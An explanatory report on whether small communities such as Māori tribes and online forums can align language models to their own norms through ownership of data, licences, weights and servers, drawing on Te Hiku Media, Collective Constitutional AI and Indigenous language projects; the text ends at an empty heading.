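# Can small communities align AI models to their own norms through local ownership?

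## What it means for a community to align and own a model

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the models that most people use and decide what text the models learn from and how they answer. Some smaller communities want models that follow their own norms, meaning what the community treats as right, fitting or forbidden. A community here is any group with shared norms and some way of deciding together, such as a tribe, a language group, a congregation or an online forum. One way to pursue this is local ownership, in which the community takes control of the training data, the licence, the model or the machines that run it, and trains the model further on its own examples.

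In New Zealand, Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, hopes to build language models for individual Māori tribes, such as Maniapoto and Tūhoe, each owned by the people whose speech it was trained on. ChatGPT already answers in fluent te reo Māori, the Māori language. But Keegan objects that overseas companies scraped the Māori text and audio behind that fluency without asking, and now own the result, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted as Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech’s values* (2026). Waatea News' *Māori-Led AI* reports that Dan Te Whenua Walker, founder of the Māori company Toitū AI, wants AI grounded in tikanga (Māori custom, the proper way of doing things), because technology adopted from overseas may not fit the collective responsibilities of Māori life. Together, these aims describe a chatbot that follows a tribe's own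 norms and does not depend on a foreign company.

Aligning a model and owning it are separate goals. *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (Waatea News, 2026) describes a framework for judging AI systems built by the Māori technologist Karaitiana Taiuru. Communities can use it to assess whether a system aligns with tikanga and whether it upholds Māori data sovereignty, the right of Māori to govern their own data. The framework keeps these criteria separate, and a system could meet either one without meeting the other.

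### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to calculate which token, usually a word or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, a computer goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly at each point to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining needs only plain text, which is why developers collect so much of it from the web.

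Almost no small community can afford to pretrain a large model. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report on models from 2024 and earlier, states that Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens and 16,000 specialised processors to train Llama 3.1 405B. At the report's price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, the processors alone would cost $400 million to $480 million.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may well produce three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction training teaches it to answer. The maker trains it on prompts paired with good responses, and often adds a step that uses people's preferences. In that step, people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which produces a preference pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs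 to score answers, and the maker then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. Much of a chatbot's manner, such as when it refuses and how firmly it gives advice, comes from these later stages.

Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of this kind. When a community does it with its own examples or judgements, it is called local fine-tuning. The starting model is called the base model, and it may already have had instruction training. The method is the same as before but takes far less computing. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them. The Waikato researchers could train a model of seven billion parameters on one consumer graphics card. But the order of the stages matters. When they gave a chat model more pretraining on plain text, it lost its ability to chat, and they had to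 train that back in.

A community can do none of this without the model's weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models on its own servers and sells access to the models. Makers of open-weight models let others download, run and change them under a licence. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, has a standard open-source licence. Meta's licences are more restrictive, and the company asked applicants for their name, date of birth, affiliation and job title before letting them download Llama 3.1. A company can also release a model's weights without disclosing its training data. *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* (Tanner and Kerry, 2025) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek published its weights but little about where its training text came from, so outsiders cannot tell whether the text includes Indigenous material or whether anyone asked permission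 to use it.

### Language, knowledge and norms

In AI research, aligning a model means getting it to behave as people intend. Aligning it to a community's norms means changing it so that its answers fit what that community considers right, appropriate or forbidden. The model's answers test this alignment only where the community's judgement differs from the one the maker trained in, because no change is needed where the two already agree.

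People often treat aligning a model with a community's norms as part of a wider hope. *Gramsci's Nightmare* (Tanglao, 2025) reposts an essay describing a hypothetical small model "built around Maori language, knowledge and values", which would draw on recordings from the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media. A model can have one of these three without the others.

ChatGPT writes te reo Māori in the standard form that schools teach and national television broadcasts, but this fluency doesn't show whose judgement its answers reflect. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls skill in many languages "necessary but not sufficient" for cultural competence.

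A model can know about a culture without handling its language well. In the Waikato tests, researchers used a version of Mistral 7B that they had fine-tuned on English instructions only. When asked in Māori about Māori matters, it showed some knowledge of the tribes and their mythology but always answered in English. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) also found that models often got more facts right about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, even though they handled Chinese and Hindi poorly.

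A community's norms are easiest to see when the model already speaks its language. On r/relationship_advice, an English-language forum on Reddit, members write about trouble with their partners and vote on one another's advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares four models' answers to 11,565 of these posts with the top-voted human comment on each. The models often used the forum's terms, such as "gaslighting" and "red flags", about as frequently as members did. But where members advised leaving, the models tended to offer sympathy, hedges and suggestions about communication. The models recommended leaving about half as often as the human commenters did on the posts where the forum agreed most strongly, many of which were about abuse or threats to safety.

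This result describes the models' defaults, since they received only the text of the post and weren't asked to answer as a member of the forum would. It doesn't show what they could do if asked. It also doesn't show that the forum is right and the models are wrong. Voting on Reddit rewards blunt advice, and van Nuenen chose the forum because blunt norms are easy to measure.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) used a narrower test to measure the gap between knowing a convention and acting on it. It tested units of measurement, which, unlike norms, have a correct answer in most countries. A French user, for example, should get a temperature in Celsius. After one or two hints in a conversation, models could nearly always name the user's country when asked outright, but they still often answered in the wrong units. Instructing the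 models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap in the larger ones.

Knowledge and norms sometimes conflict. At Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, participants in a programme for First Nations, Inuit and Métis people built visRecall, a prototype for learning Nsyilxcn, the language of the Syilx Okanagan people. Mila's *Indigenous Pathfinders in AI* (2026) describes visRecall's database, which sorts material into three tiers, from sacred knowledge that must never circulate to items anyone may see. A chatbot that had learned the sacred tier and answered questions about it correctly would do very well on a test of facts, but would break the community's norm each time it answered.

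### Four layers of ownership

"Ownership" is a slightly awkward word here. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop by the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who sees data as a living taonga, or treasure, which people look after rather than own. For a model, the practical matter is control of four things.

- The data are the recordings, texts and judgements that go into training. Whoever holds them decides who gets a copy.
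- The licence sets the terms on which others may use the data or the model. Under a custodial licence, a guardian holds them for the community and permits only uses that fit its rules.
- The weights are the model itself. Anyone with a copy can run it and train it further, and nobody can change that copy from afar.
- The machines are the computers the model runs on. Their operator can usually see what users type, and can switch the service off.

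One of Keegan's projects shows how easily the legal rights to a model, control over its release, and the computers it runs on can end up with different parties. Keegan and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, using under eight hours of recordings of one speaker, Ngaringi Katipa. Under ordinary intellectual property rules, the voice is Katipa's. Keegan has not released the model publicly and wants guardianship to pass to the three tribes Katipa belongs to. But a Wellington company, Catalyst IT, supplies the computing power, which it donated for one year. The tribes could therefore become the voice's guardians and still have to find a new host, or run it themselves on a local computer, which the software allows.

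Hobbyists who run open-weight models at home own the machine and their copy of the weights, but the model's maker controls the licence, and the hobbyists may never see the training data. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, where members value privacy and a system that stays the same unless they change it. One member did not want to send data to "some American company".

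A licence can also exist without giving a community control of the model. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), written with the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, describes how Meta built speech models for four Indigenous languages in Canada. Meta scraped the recordings from a provider, apparently against the provider's terms, and released the models without the speakers' knowledge. Pine and the two organisations ask that communities own both the data and the models entirely. DataSov AI, a prototype from the Mila programme, comes close to this by keeping the data, the computing and the resulting model on a private network that the community owns.

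Owning any one layer does not by itself change the model's answers. If a tribe copies an open-weight model onto its own server, the model replies exactly as it did before. Ownership lets the tribe retrain the model and gives some assurance that nobody else will undo the work. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) likewise treats community ownership as a matter of who builds a model, and evaluation as a separate question. A foreign company could also train a model that follows a tribe's norms closely and keep all four layers for itself. Some writers make local fit part of the definition of sovereignty. Barraclough (2026), in *Sovereign AI*, holds that a model "with little local awareness is not sovereign", wherever it runs. That is reasonable to want, but including it in the definition hides the step that most needs checking, which is whether ownership leads to local fit.

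### The claim as a chain of conditions

Supporters tend to present greater accuracy and local ownership as benefits that come together. In *Aligning AI with Culture*, published in Communications of the ACM, Samuel Greengard writes that models fitted to a local language and culture usually give a more accurate picture, and that local people also gain ownership of them. A small community can align a model through local ownership only if six conditions hold.

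1. The community can say what its norms are. Failure would look like a quarrel over who speaks for it, or a set of norms that reflects its loudest members. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) raises this risk for online forums, where the visible record comes from active members and moderators, and those who left are missing from it.
2. It can turn those norms into data. A community might instead gather a large body of text in its language that contains few of its judgements, or contains somebody else's. Tanner and Kerry describe researchers who trained models for Nheengatu, a Brazilian Indigenous language, partly on Bible translations made mostly by colonial priests. The researchers marked that data as potentially toxic and would not use it in a working system unless the community explicitly agreed.
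3. It can keep control of the data. Here failure is a copy in a company's training set, with no practical way to get it back.
4. It can get a suitable base model. The available ones might handle the language badly, carry a licence the community cannot accept, or need machines it cannot afford.
5. Training moves the model's values. This link could fail quietly. The model picks up the community's greetings, vocabulary and tone, and its verdicts on hard cases stay where the original maker left them. Or the verdicts move on the questions in the training set and nowhere else.
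6. The result is good enough to use. If it is not, members try the community's model a few times and go back to ChatGPT.

How hard the last requirement is to meet depends on what the model is for. Calgary Journal's *Create change* (2026) profiles an entrepreneur named Gwin, who worked with Indigenous elders and community members to train a model that flags racist or false content about Indigenous peoples. That model has to do only one task well, whereas a general chatbot has to follow the community's norms on any subject a user brings up and competes with the largest companies' best products.

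Because every condition has to hold, moderate doubt about each one can make it unlikely that all of them will. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all six would hold about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The four-in-five figure is only illustrative, and the real odds surely differ between conditions and between communities. The failures also have different consequences. A community that loses control of its data may still have a model that follows its norms. If training never changes the model's values, the community keeps its data, licence and servers, but it may take some time to notice that the model's answers still reflect someone else's values.

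## How a community's norms are turned into training data

People often experience a norm as a sense that a certain answer would be wrong, but a model cannot be trained on that sense. Training requires prompts with good answers to imitate, preference pairs, or written principles that a second model can apply to produce preference pairs. Communities can turn their norms into these forms in several ways.

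| Method | What members supply | What the trainer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Answers to fixed questions | Percentages, which someone must rewrite as prompts and answers |
| Vote on principles | Statements, and votes on one another's statements | A list of principles |
| Deliberation | Arguments and replies in a meeting | An agreed text, sometimes with reasons |
| Ranking of model answers | A choice between two answers | Preference pairs |
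| Recognised authorities | Rulings, corrections and permissions from elders or other experts | Approved answers, and a list of what to leave out |
| Traces of behaviour | Posts, votes and removals that already exist | Inferred preference pairs |

### Surveys and rankings

A survey is cheap and can reach every member, including those who never speak at meetings. The Sri Lankan project LKValues, which pairs a survey with a dataset, uses this method for the whole country. But turning survey percentages into training examples can hide disagreement. If 70% of a congregation says that a couple should see a minister before separating, and the trainer writes one answer per question, the model will give that advice every time, as if everyone had agreed. The survey also misses any condition its designers didn't ask about, such as "unless one of them is violent".

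Ranking model answers avoids the rewriting, because members judge the kind of text the model will produce. But a preference pair records only which answer members preferred. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data leave the underlying values unstated, whereas people can read, cite and dispute a written principle. Members can also choose only between the answers they are shown, so if a base model wrote both and neither fits the community's norms, the pair trains the model towards the less bad one.

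Ranking takes many judgements from people who know the norms well, and a small language community may have few such people. Marivate (2026) writes in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that checking whether an answer is culturally appropriate takes deep knowledge of both language and culture, and that people with this knowledge are exceptionally scarce for many languages.

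### Votes on written principles

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, starts with a list of principles written by people, called a constitution. The model first revises its own answers to fit the principles and learns from the revisions. Then a model, rather than a person, compares thousands of pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices are used as preferences for further training.

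In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and each participant had to vote on 30 before writing one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training could not meet, 275 statements remained.

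To choose among them, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and found two. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees multiplied by the share of the second:

consensus score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50). The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, equivalent to roughly 85% agreement in both groups (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", they had 75 principles.

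They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other declined to answer. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. Their experiment shows that a model can be trained on the public's principles without becoming less capable, but it gives weaker evidence that the model follows them.

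The process required much more than majority support, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. Participants proposed one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution took no position. On such questions, the model relies on what it learned earlier. A community that filters for consensus in this way could end up with principles that nearly everyone shares, including the base model's maker, and lose the ones that made it want its own model.

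Broad principles also hide disagreement. Nearly everyone wants a respectful chatbot, but people disagree about whether contradicting an elder is respectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest also asking participants to judge particular cases. They left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

Many online forums already have written rules, which a moderator might simply give to a model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) warns against this for forums that govern themselves. Volunteer moderators apply a rule with knowledge of the forum's history and members, and they lose that expertise if they stop doing the work. They may also reword rules that the AI keeps misapplying, until the forum's norms depend partly on what software can apply. The same could happen to a community that edits its principles for training.

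### Who speaks for the community

Voting gives every member an equal say, which is itself a norm that not all communities share. Some decide by talking until nobody objects. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes work with the Tenondé Porã community, about 1,500 Guarani Mbya people on the edge of São Paulo. In meetings with its leaders, everyone could speak and the discussion moved towards consensus at its own pace. In 2023 researchers from IBM and the University of São Paulo ran 14 workshops at the community's high school, where students tried out a writing assistant in their language. Afterwards the community became worried about exposing its language and culture to the internet, and asked the researchers to suspend the project while it deliberated. They stopped, having collected no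 language data.

This deliberation established what the community wanted at that point, but it produced no training data. Deliberation can also leave a record of people's reasons, which a tally of votes cannot. It is slow, though, and the resulting text reflects the people who had the time and confidence to take part.

Other matters belong to people with recognised standing. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) quotes Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, who says that the meaning of knowledge shifts when nobody in the community has vouched for it as right and truthful. He adds that information about a family, subtribe or tribe is collective, held by many people at once. A developer therefore needs someone to vouch for the material, but can't treat that person as its sole owner.

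Pine and the two language organisations suggest that communities ask technology companies how they check that the speakers they work with have the "mandate and authority" to share what belongs to the community. They also ask for ongoing consent throughout a project, including before anyone releases a model. An elder's consent to a recording for a dictionary, for example, doesn't cover using it to train a chatbot.

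Developers who rely on a community's authorities may miss members who want a norm to change but have no standing to say so. Who holds authority may also be in dispute. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) recounts how Christians' use of a new Bible translation set off a conflict within Zoquipan, an Indigenous community in the Mexican state of Nayarit. A developer who had recruited advisers through the church there would probably have collected different norms from one who had not.

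Some Indigenous critics doubt that norms can be converted into training data. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026) reports on a study that drew principles for AI from the Māori value of kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, and the Navajo philosophy of hózhó, or balance and harmony. Karaitiana Taiuru objected that treating the two as comparable units loses their "specific, irreducible, culturally grounded content". Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, said that Navajo people in deserts and river valleys have their own local knowledge, and that she could not see how any of it would translate into AI. Taiuru concluded that Indigenous people should decide which data AI may use and which it may never use. A list of excluded data may be the only part of a community's norms that can be converted largely intact, since the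 developer only has to leave that data out.

### Traces of behaviour

Forums produce a record of what members accept without anyone running a survey. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* turns that record into preference pairs. Software first converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings lie close together. For a given post, it then finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and identifies where their replies cluster. A candidate reply in a crowded area counts as preferred over one in a sparse area.

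The researchers tested the method on seven Reddit forums where votes showed which of two replies members liked better. It picked the preferred reply 57% to 72% of the time, depending on the forum. Guessing would get 50%, and a reward model trained on labelled preferences got 65% to 80%. The method was generally least accurate where members were most divided.

Learning from the replies a community accepts spares its members from labeling examples. The researchers also applied this method to support groups for people with eating disorders, where labeling could distress members again. But they caution that acceptance isn't endorsement or consent. A reply may stay up because no moderator saw it, and the data leaves out members who never post. The method also favors typical replies, so a wise but unusual one would score badly even if members would have admired it.

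### Adding up the answers

Even if every member answers honestly and completely, someone has to combine the answers. In a community of 300 people where 60% hold the majority view on each of three independent questions, about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 65 people, hold all three majority views. With ten such questions, the share falls to about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰), or two people. A model that follows the majority on all ten would have a set of views that almost nobody in the community holds.

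Real opinions are rarely independent. If the same 60% of members were in the majority on all three questions, 60% would share all three views, but if different members were in the minority on each question, possibly nobody would. The share also depends on the size of the majorities. With 90% majorities on ten independent questions, about 35% of members would share all ten views. A member can find a model useful without sharing every view, but with 60% majorities, the average member would disagree with four of the model's ten verdicts.

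Majority views can also contradict each other, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose a tribe has to decide whether its model may tell a certain story, and its members fall into three equal groups.

| | Is the story sacred? | Must the model never tell sacred stories? | May it tell this one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second third | Yes | No | Yes |
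| Last third | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each member's views are consistent, but separate majorities hold that the story is sacred, that the model must never tell sacred stories, and that it may tell this one. If the tribe votes on principles, the resulting data will train the model to refuse to tell the story, but if members rank answers about this story, the data will train the model to tell it. A project that combines the two methods would give the model contradictory training.

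Group-aware consensus gives dissenters some protection because a small group counts as much as a large one in the multiplication. But it protects only groups that the software detects. The software detected two opinion groups among 1,002 people, so a minority of thirty would have been counted as part of a larger group.

Beltoft and colleagues propose recording disagreement in the constitution itself. Their example is Denmark, but a tribe or forum could use the same procedure. A deliberative body marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, meaning deliberately left open. For a contested provision, the document includes the minority's wording beside the main one and notes who proposed it and why. The same body drafts both so that the minority's version is written as well as the main one. When a user raises a contested matter, the model might present the range of views, use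 the main wording unless the setting calls for the minority's, or refer the question to a person.

A disagreement counts as contested only if it persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to a constituency. The process therefore records no text for someone who dissents alone, and in a community of 200 a constituency might be one family. Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. This is evidence that the process resists sabotage under the simulation's assumptions, but not that real people would accept the result. The simulation also doesn't settle who may set up the process, since nobody can have voted on the rules for the first vote. Beltoft and colleagues recognise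 this difficulty and ask designers to be open about their mandate.

Dissenters could also leave and train their own version. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues for this using the example of video game characters. Bankers who dislike the standard portrayal of bankers could form a subgroup, "bankers for Bitcoin", and produce their own. The paper argues that a process run by the community gives it more power than a company's consultation, which can amount to "participation-washing". It also concedes that some communities lack the time, money or skills to train even a LoRA. Splitting would be harder for a tribe with only a few thousand usable sentences, because each group would have less data and fewer people to check it.

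Opinions also change after the vote. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists difficulties encountered in Democratic Inputs to AI, an OpenAI programme that funded experiments in collective decisions about how models should behave. Public opinion shifted often, the selection of participants introduced bias, and views on polarising issues were hard to combine. Until someone pays to retrain it, a fine-tuned model reflects the opinions people gave when they voted.

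### Why available text is a poor stand-in

Since asking people is slow, developers often train on whatever text exists in the community's language. For many Indigenous languages, much of that text is the Bible. Pinhanez and colleagues found New Testament translations in 39 languages, nearly all of them spoken in Brazil, including 5,726 verses in Nheengatu, a language spoken mainly in the Amazon. They attribute the translations to Jesuits in the early colonial period and evangelical churches over the past century. The text is in the community's language, but its norms are those of people who came to change the community. The researchers therefore used this "toxic" text only in laboratory experiments unless the community agreed otherwise. They built a Nheengatu machine translator for speakers from dictionary examples, course material and similar sources.

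The same group measured how Bible text affects a translation model for the related language Guarani Mbya (Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*). Adding Bible verses to dictionary data improved the translations, even of sentences that had nothing to do with the Bible. But 14 of 300 outputs, or 4.7%, showed possible traces of scripture, though some of these are doubtful. One sentence that meant "he killed three tapirs" came out as "he killed three of the jesus". A stray word like this is easy to spot, but a missionary's view of marriage would be harder to detect in a chatbot, since the chatbot's answers could be fluent and free of biblical words.

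Bad examples do more harm in a small dataset, because each one makes up more of the data. When Pinhanez and colleagues removed about 6% of their Nheengatu sentence pairs and corrected errors in about 10%, the average score on a standard measure of translation quality roughly doubled. The model had learned to reproduce mistakes it had seen only a few times.

Later projects avoided relying on the Bible. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) excluded all religious text and used writers' work with their consent. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues, 2026) built its collection around the Brazilian Constitution, which fifteen Indigenous translators had put into Nheengatu over two years. Religious text makes up 0.2% of the collection.

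This is much better language data, and Indigenous people chose the words. But as a record of norms it has a similar weakness to the Bible, because its rules are the Brazilian state's. A model that learned them perfectly could accurately describe the law on civil registration but would have learned nothing about how Nheengatu speakers think a guest should behave.

Written text also misses much of what people say aloud. Carraro and colleagues' first models, trained only on written text, did badly on everyday conversation. After the team added 3,408 sentence pairs, about a third of them transcribed speech, scores on conversation roughly doubled, while scores on written text barely changed. If a community passes on its norms mainly by talking, a collection of its documents could miss them too.

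Spelling also required a decision. The Nheengatu sources follow at least four writing traditions, and words with more than one spelling make up 70% of the running text. Whichever spelling a model produces will look unfamiliar to some readers. Carraro and colleagues recorded the tradition behind each sentence and left the choice of spelling to the community.

### When a commercial model writes the examples

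A community that has 300 good examples but needs 10,000 can ask a large commercial model to write the rest. Tanner and Kerry note that many small models already learn from text generated by a larger one, a practice called distillation. The text is cheap, clean and fluent, but it also reflects the larger model's habits, including what it advises, when it refuses and how much it hedges, and the smaller model learns them too.

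In Van Nuenen's comparison with r/relationship_advice, the models were less ready than members to recommend leaving a partner. If one of those models wrote the forum's training examples without further guidance, the forum might train its own model on the very advice it had wanted to replace. Careful instructions and real examples in the prompt would probably narrow the gap, but the training examples would still reflect the commercial model's tendencies in cases the instructions didn't cover.

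Constitutional AI carries the same risk, but it is harder to see. The community writes a principle such as "choose the response that is most respectful", and a model then applies it thousands of times. If the model learned what counts as respectful from an American company's training, many of the preferences will reflect that training, even though the community wrote every principle.

Synthetic data had mixed effects when Carraro and colleagues tried two kinds. They had Claude Fable 5 produce a Portuguese version of *The Little Prince* to go with an existing Nheengatu translation, and adding the pairs slightly lowered their translator's scores. Another set, which used machine translation to teach 43 legal terms that the translator kept getting wrong, slightly raised the scores of the smaller of their two models. The scores measure translation quality, so they don't settle how synthetic data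 affects values, but they do suggest testing each batch before relying on it.

The safest approach is probably to have the commercial model write the questions and members write or choose the answers. If that is too much work, members can review answers the model wrote, although at two minutes each, 10,000 examples would take more than 330 hours. Reviewers will catch an answer that breaks a norm outright, but they are more likely to miss an omission. For example, they may not notice that the model never suggests speaking to an aunt first, as any member would have.

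## Community-held datasets and custodial licences

A community with recordings, texts or judgements to train on must decide who will hold them and what others may do with them. The best-documented example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitāia, a small town in the far north of New Zealand. The station, which five tribes own collectively, has built working speech technology and refuses to release the data behind it openly.

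### Collecting 310 hours of speech

Te Hiku went on air in 1990 and kept much of what it broadcast. Its archive includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article from the chip maker Nvidia. In 2013 elders from the region agreed that the station should put this material online, where tribe members who had moved away could hear it. The station built its own platform, although YouTube or Facebook would have hosted the material for free. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) points out that people who upload material to Google's services give Google the right to make derivative works from it, which may include training AI models that Google then sells.

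The station also wanted transcripts, so that learners could read along with interviews and look up unfamiliar expressions. Few people knew the language well enough to write them. A speech recogniser could produce them automatically, but training one takes many hours of already transcribed speech. According to Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the staff prepared sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and asked people to read them aloud. Many learners who couldn't have transcribed an elder's speech could read a sentence from a screen, and each reading gave the station a recording with matching text.

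Te Hiku first invited elders to the station to read phrases, but it needed far more speech than they could provide, and younger voices as well. In 2018 (the year The Spinoff gives), it launched a competition among Māori groups, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, with $5,000 for the group that recorded the most. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings totalling 310 hours, or a little over seven minutes per person. The prize cost about $16 per hour of speech, not counting staff time.

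People also took part because they trusted the station. Te Mihinga Komene, an educator who recorded 4,000 phrases, recalled its promise as "We look after it, but you still own your audio". Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who later joined the project, thinks only a Māori organisation could have collected so much.

Many smaller communities could not repeat this. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) notes that Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population. Their language is also close enough to English in its alphabet and sounds for existing speech software to work with it. The Makah, an Indigenous people of the Pacific Northwest coast, have around a dozen speakers left. Seven minutes of reading from each speaker would produce less than an hour and a half of speech, in a language where a single word can express a whole English sentence.

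### Who decides when a tool is ready

Te Hiku made its first speech recogniser by adapting an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and it reached 86% accuracy. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by station staff, reports that they then moved to a newer design from Nvidia and increased the training audio from about 400 hours to 5,000. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the correct transcript, fell from 27% to 10%. (An accuracy of 86% would normally mean an error rate of 14%, so the 86% and 27% figures probably come from different tests.) Lee reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, which means about one word in twelve is wrong in Māori and more than one in six in mixed speech.

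That is good enough for Te Hiku to offer a transcription service, Kaituhi, and a pronunciation app, Rongo. A Cook Islands researcher also used the data as a base for a speech recogniser in a related language, which reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech.

Because the station controls the models, Māori speakers decide when one is ready for use. In the Far North, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo*, to listen, sounds like "hakarongo", though the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions of the recogniser spelled such words correctly. The engineers then trained a version with a lower overall error rate, but it sometimes spelled the sound as "h". It turned *whakamua*, meaning forward, into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The language specialists held the model back because it failed the tribes the station answers to. They were willing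 to tolerate another new fault, confusing the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because either word was grammatical there.

The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to link the sound too strongly to the letter "h". They added about 90 hours from the Kōrero Māori project, the campaign behind the competition, which had gathered regional accents. They also added more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. The model recovered the local pronunciation, and its overall score improved. A company that looked only at the average score would probably have released the faulty version.

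Te Hiku's work is good evidence that a community can own its data, build useful tools from them and hold those tools to its own standards. It doesn't test whether a model can follow a community's norms, because a speech recogniser transcribes what people say regardless of whether it is appropriate. It doesn't give advice, refuse requests or judge who may hear a story. People at Te Hiku make those judgements when they choose what to record, whom to give access and which model to release. A tribal chatbot would have to make some of them itself, in conversations that no specialist was reading.

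### The Waikato-Maniapoto voice

Te Hiku also worked on a synthetic voice. Its early attempts weren't good enough to release, but University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice* describes a later version as high quality and distinctly Northern. Although other Māori owned the tool, it didn't have the accent of the Waikato or Maniapoto tribes, and the project description raises the question of what they could do if they wanted a voice of their own.

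Keegan and Eng then built a voice from 7 hours and 45 minutes of cleaned recordings, which shows how little data such a tool now needs. Katipa first read passages from books, which gave 4.5 hours of speech, and then recorded a list of words and sentences chosen to include very rare ones. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* instead reports about 10 hours of speech a day, or roughly 2,200 sentences. Ten usable hours in a day is unlikely, but ten hours in total before cleaning would be consistent with the smaller figure.

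The voice has a word error rate of 6.78%. Researchers usually measure this by running synthetic speech through a speech recogniser, so it shows whether the words are clear, not whether the accent is right. People are better judges of accent. Keegan and Eng played human and synthetic recordings to 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives. The listeners told the two apart 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

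Google paid for much of this. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) reports that the company emailed Keegan to offer an unsolicited, unrestricted gift. The university has not disclosed the amount but calls it substantial. Google claimed no ownership, so Keegan is free to pass guardianship to Katipa's tribes (Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa).

Te Hiku has needed outside money as well. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists $15 million in funding among the station's achievements. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) reports that much of the station's recent work belongs to Papa Reo, a seven-year programme funded by New Zealand's government to help small Indigenous communities build their own language tools. The government funds Papa Reo even though Te Hiku keeps the Māori data closed. Both projects have therefore kept control partly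 because their funders allowed it. A community whose funder insisted on open release would have to give up either the funding or control of its data.

### Inside the Kaitiakitanga licence

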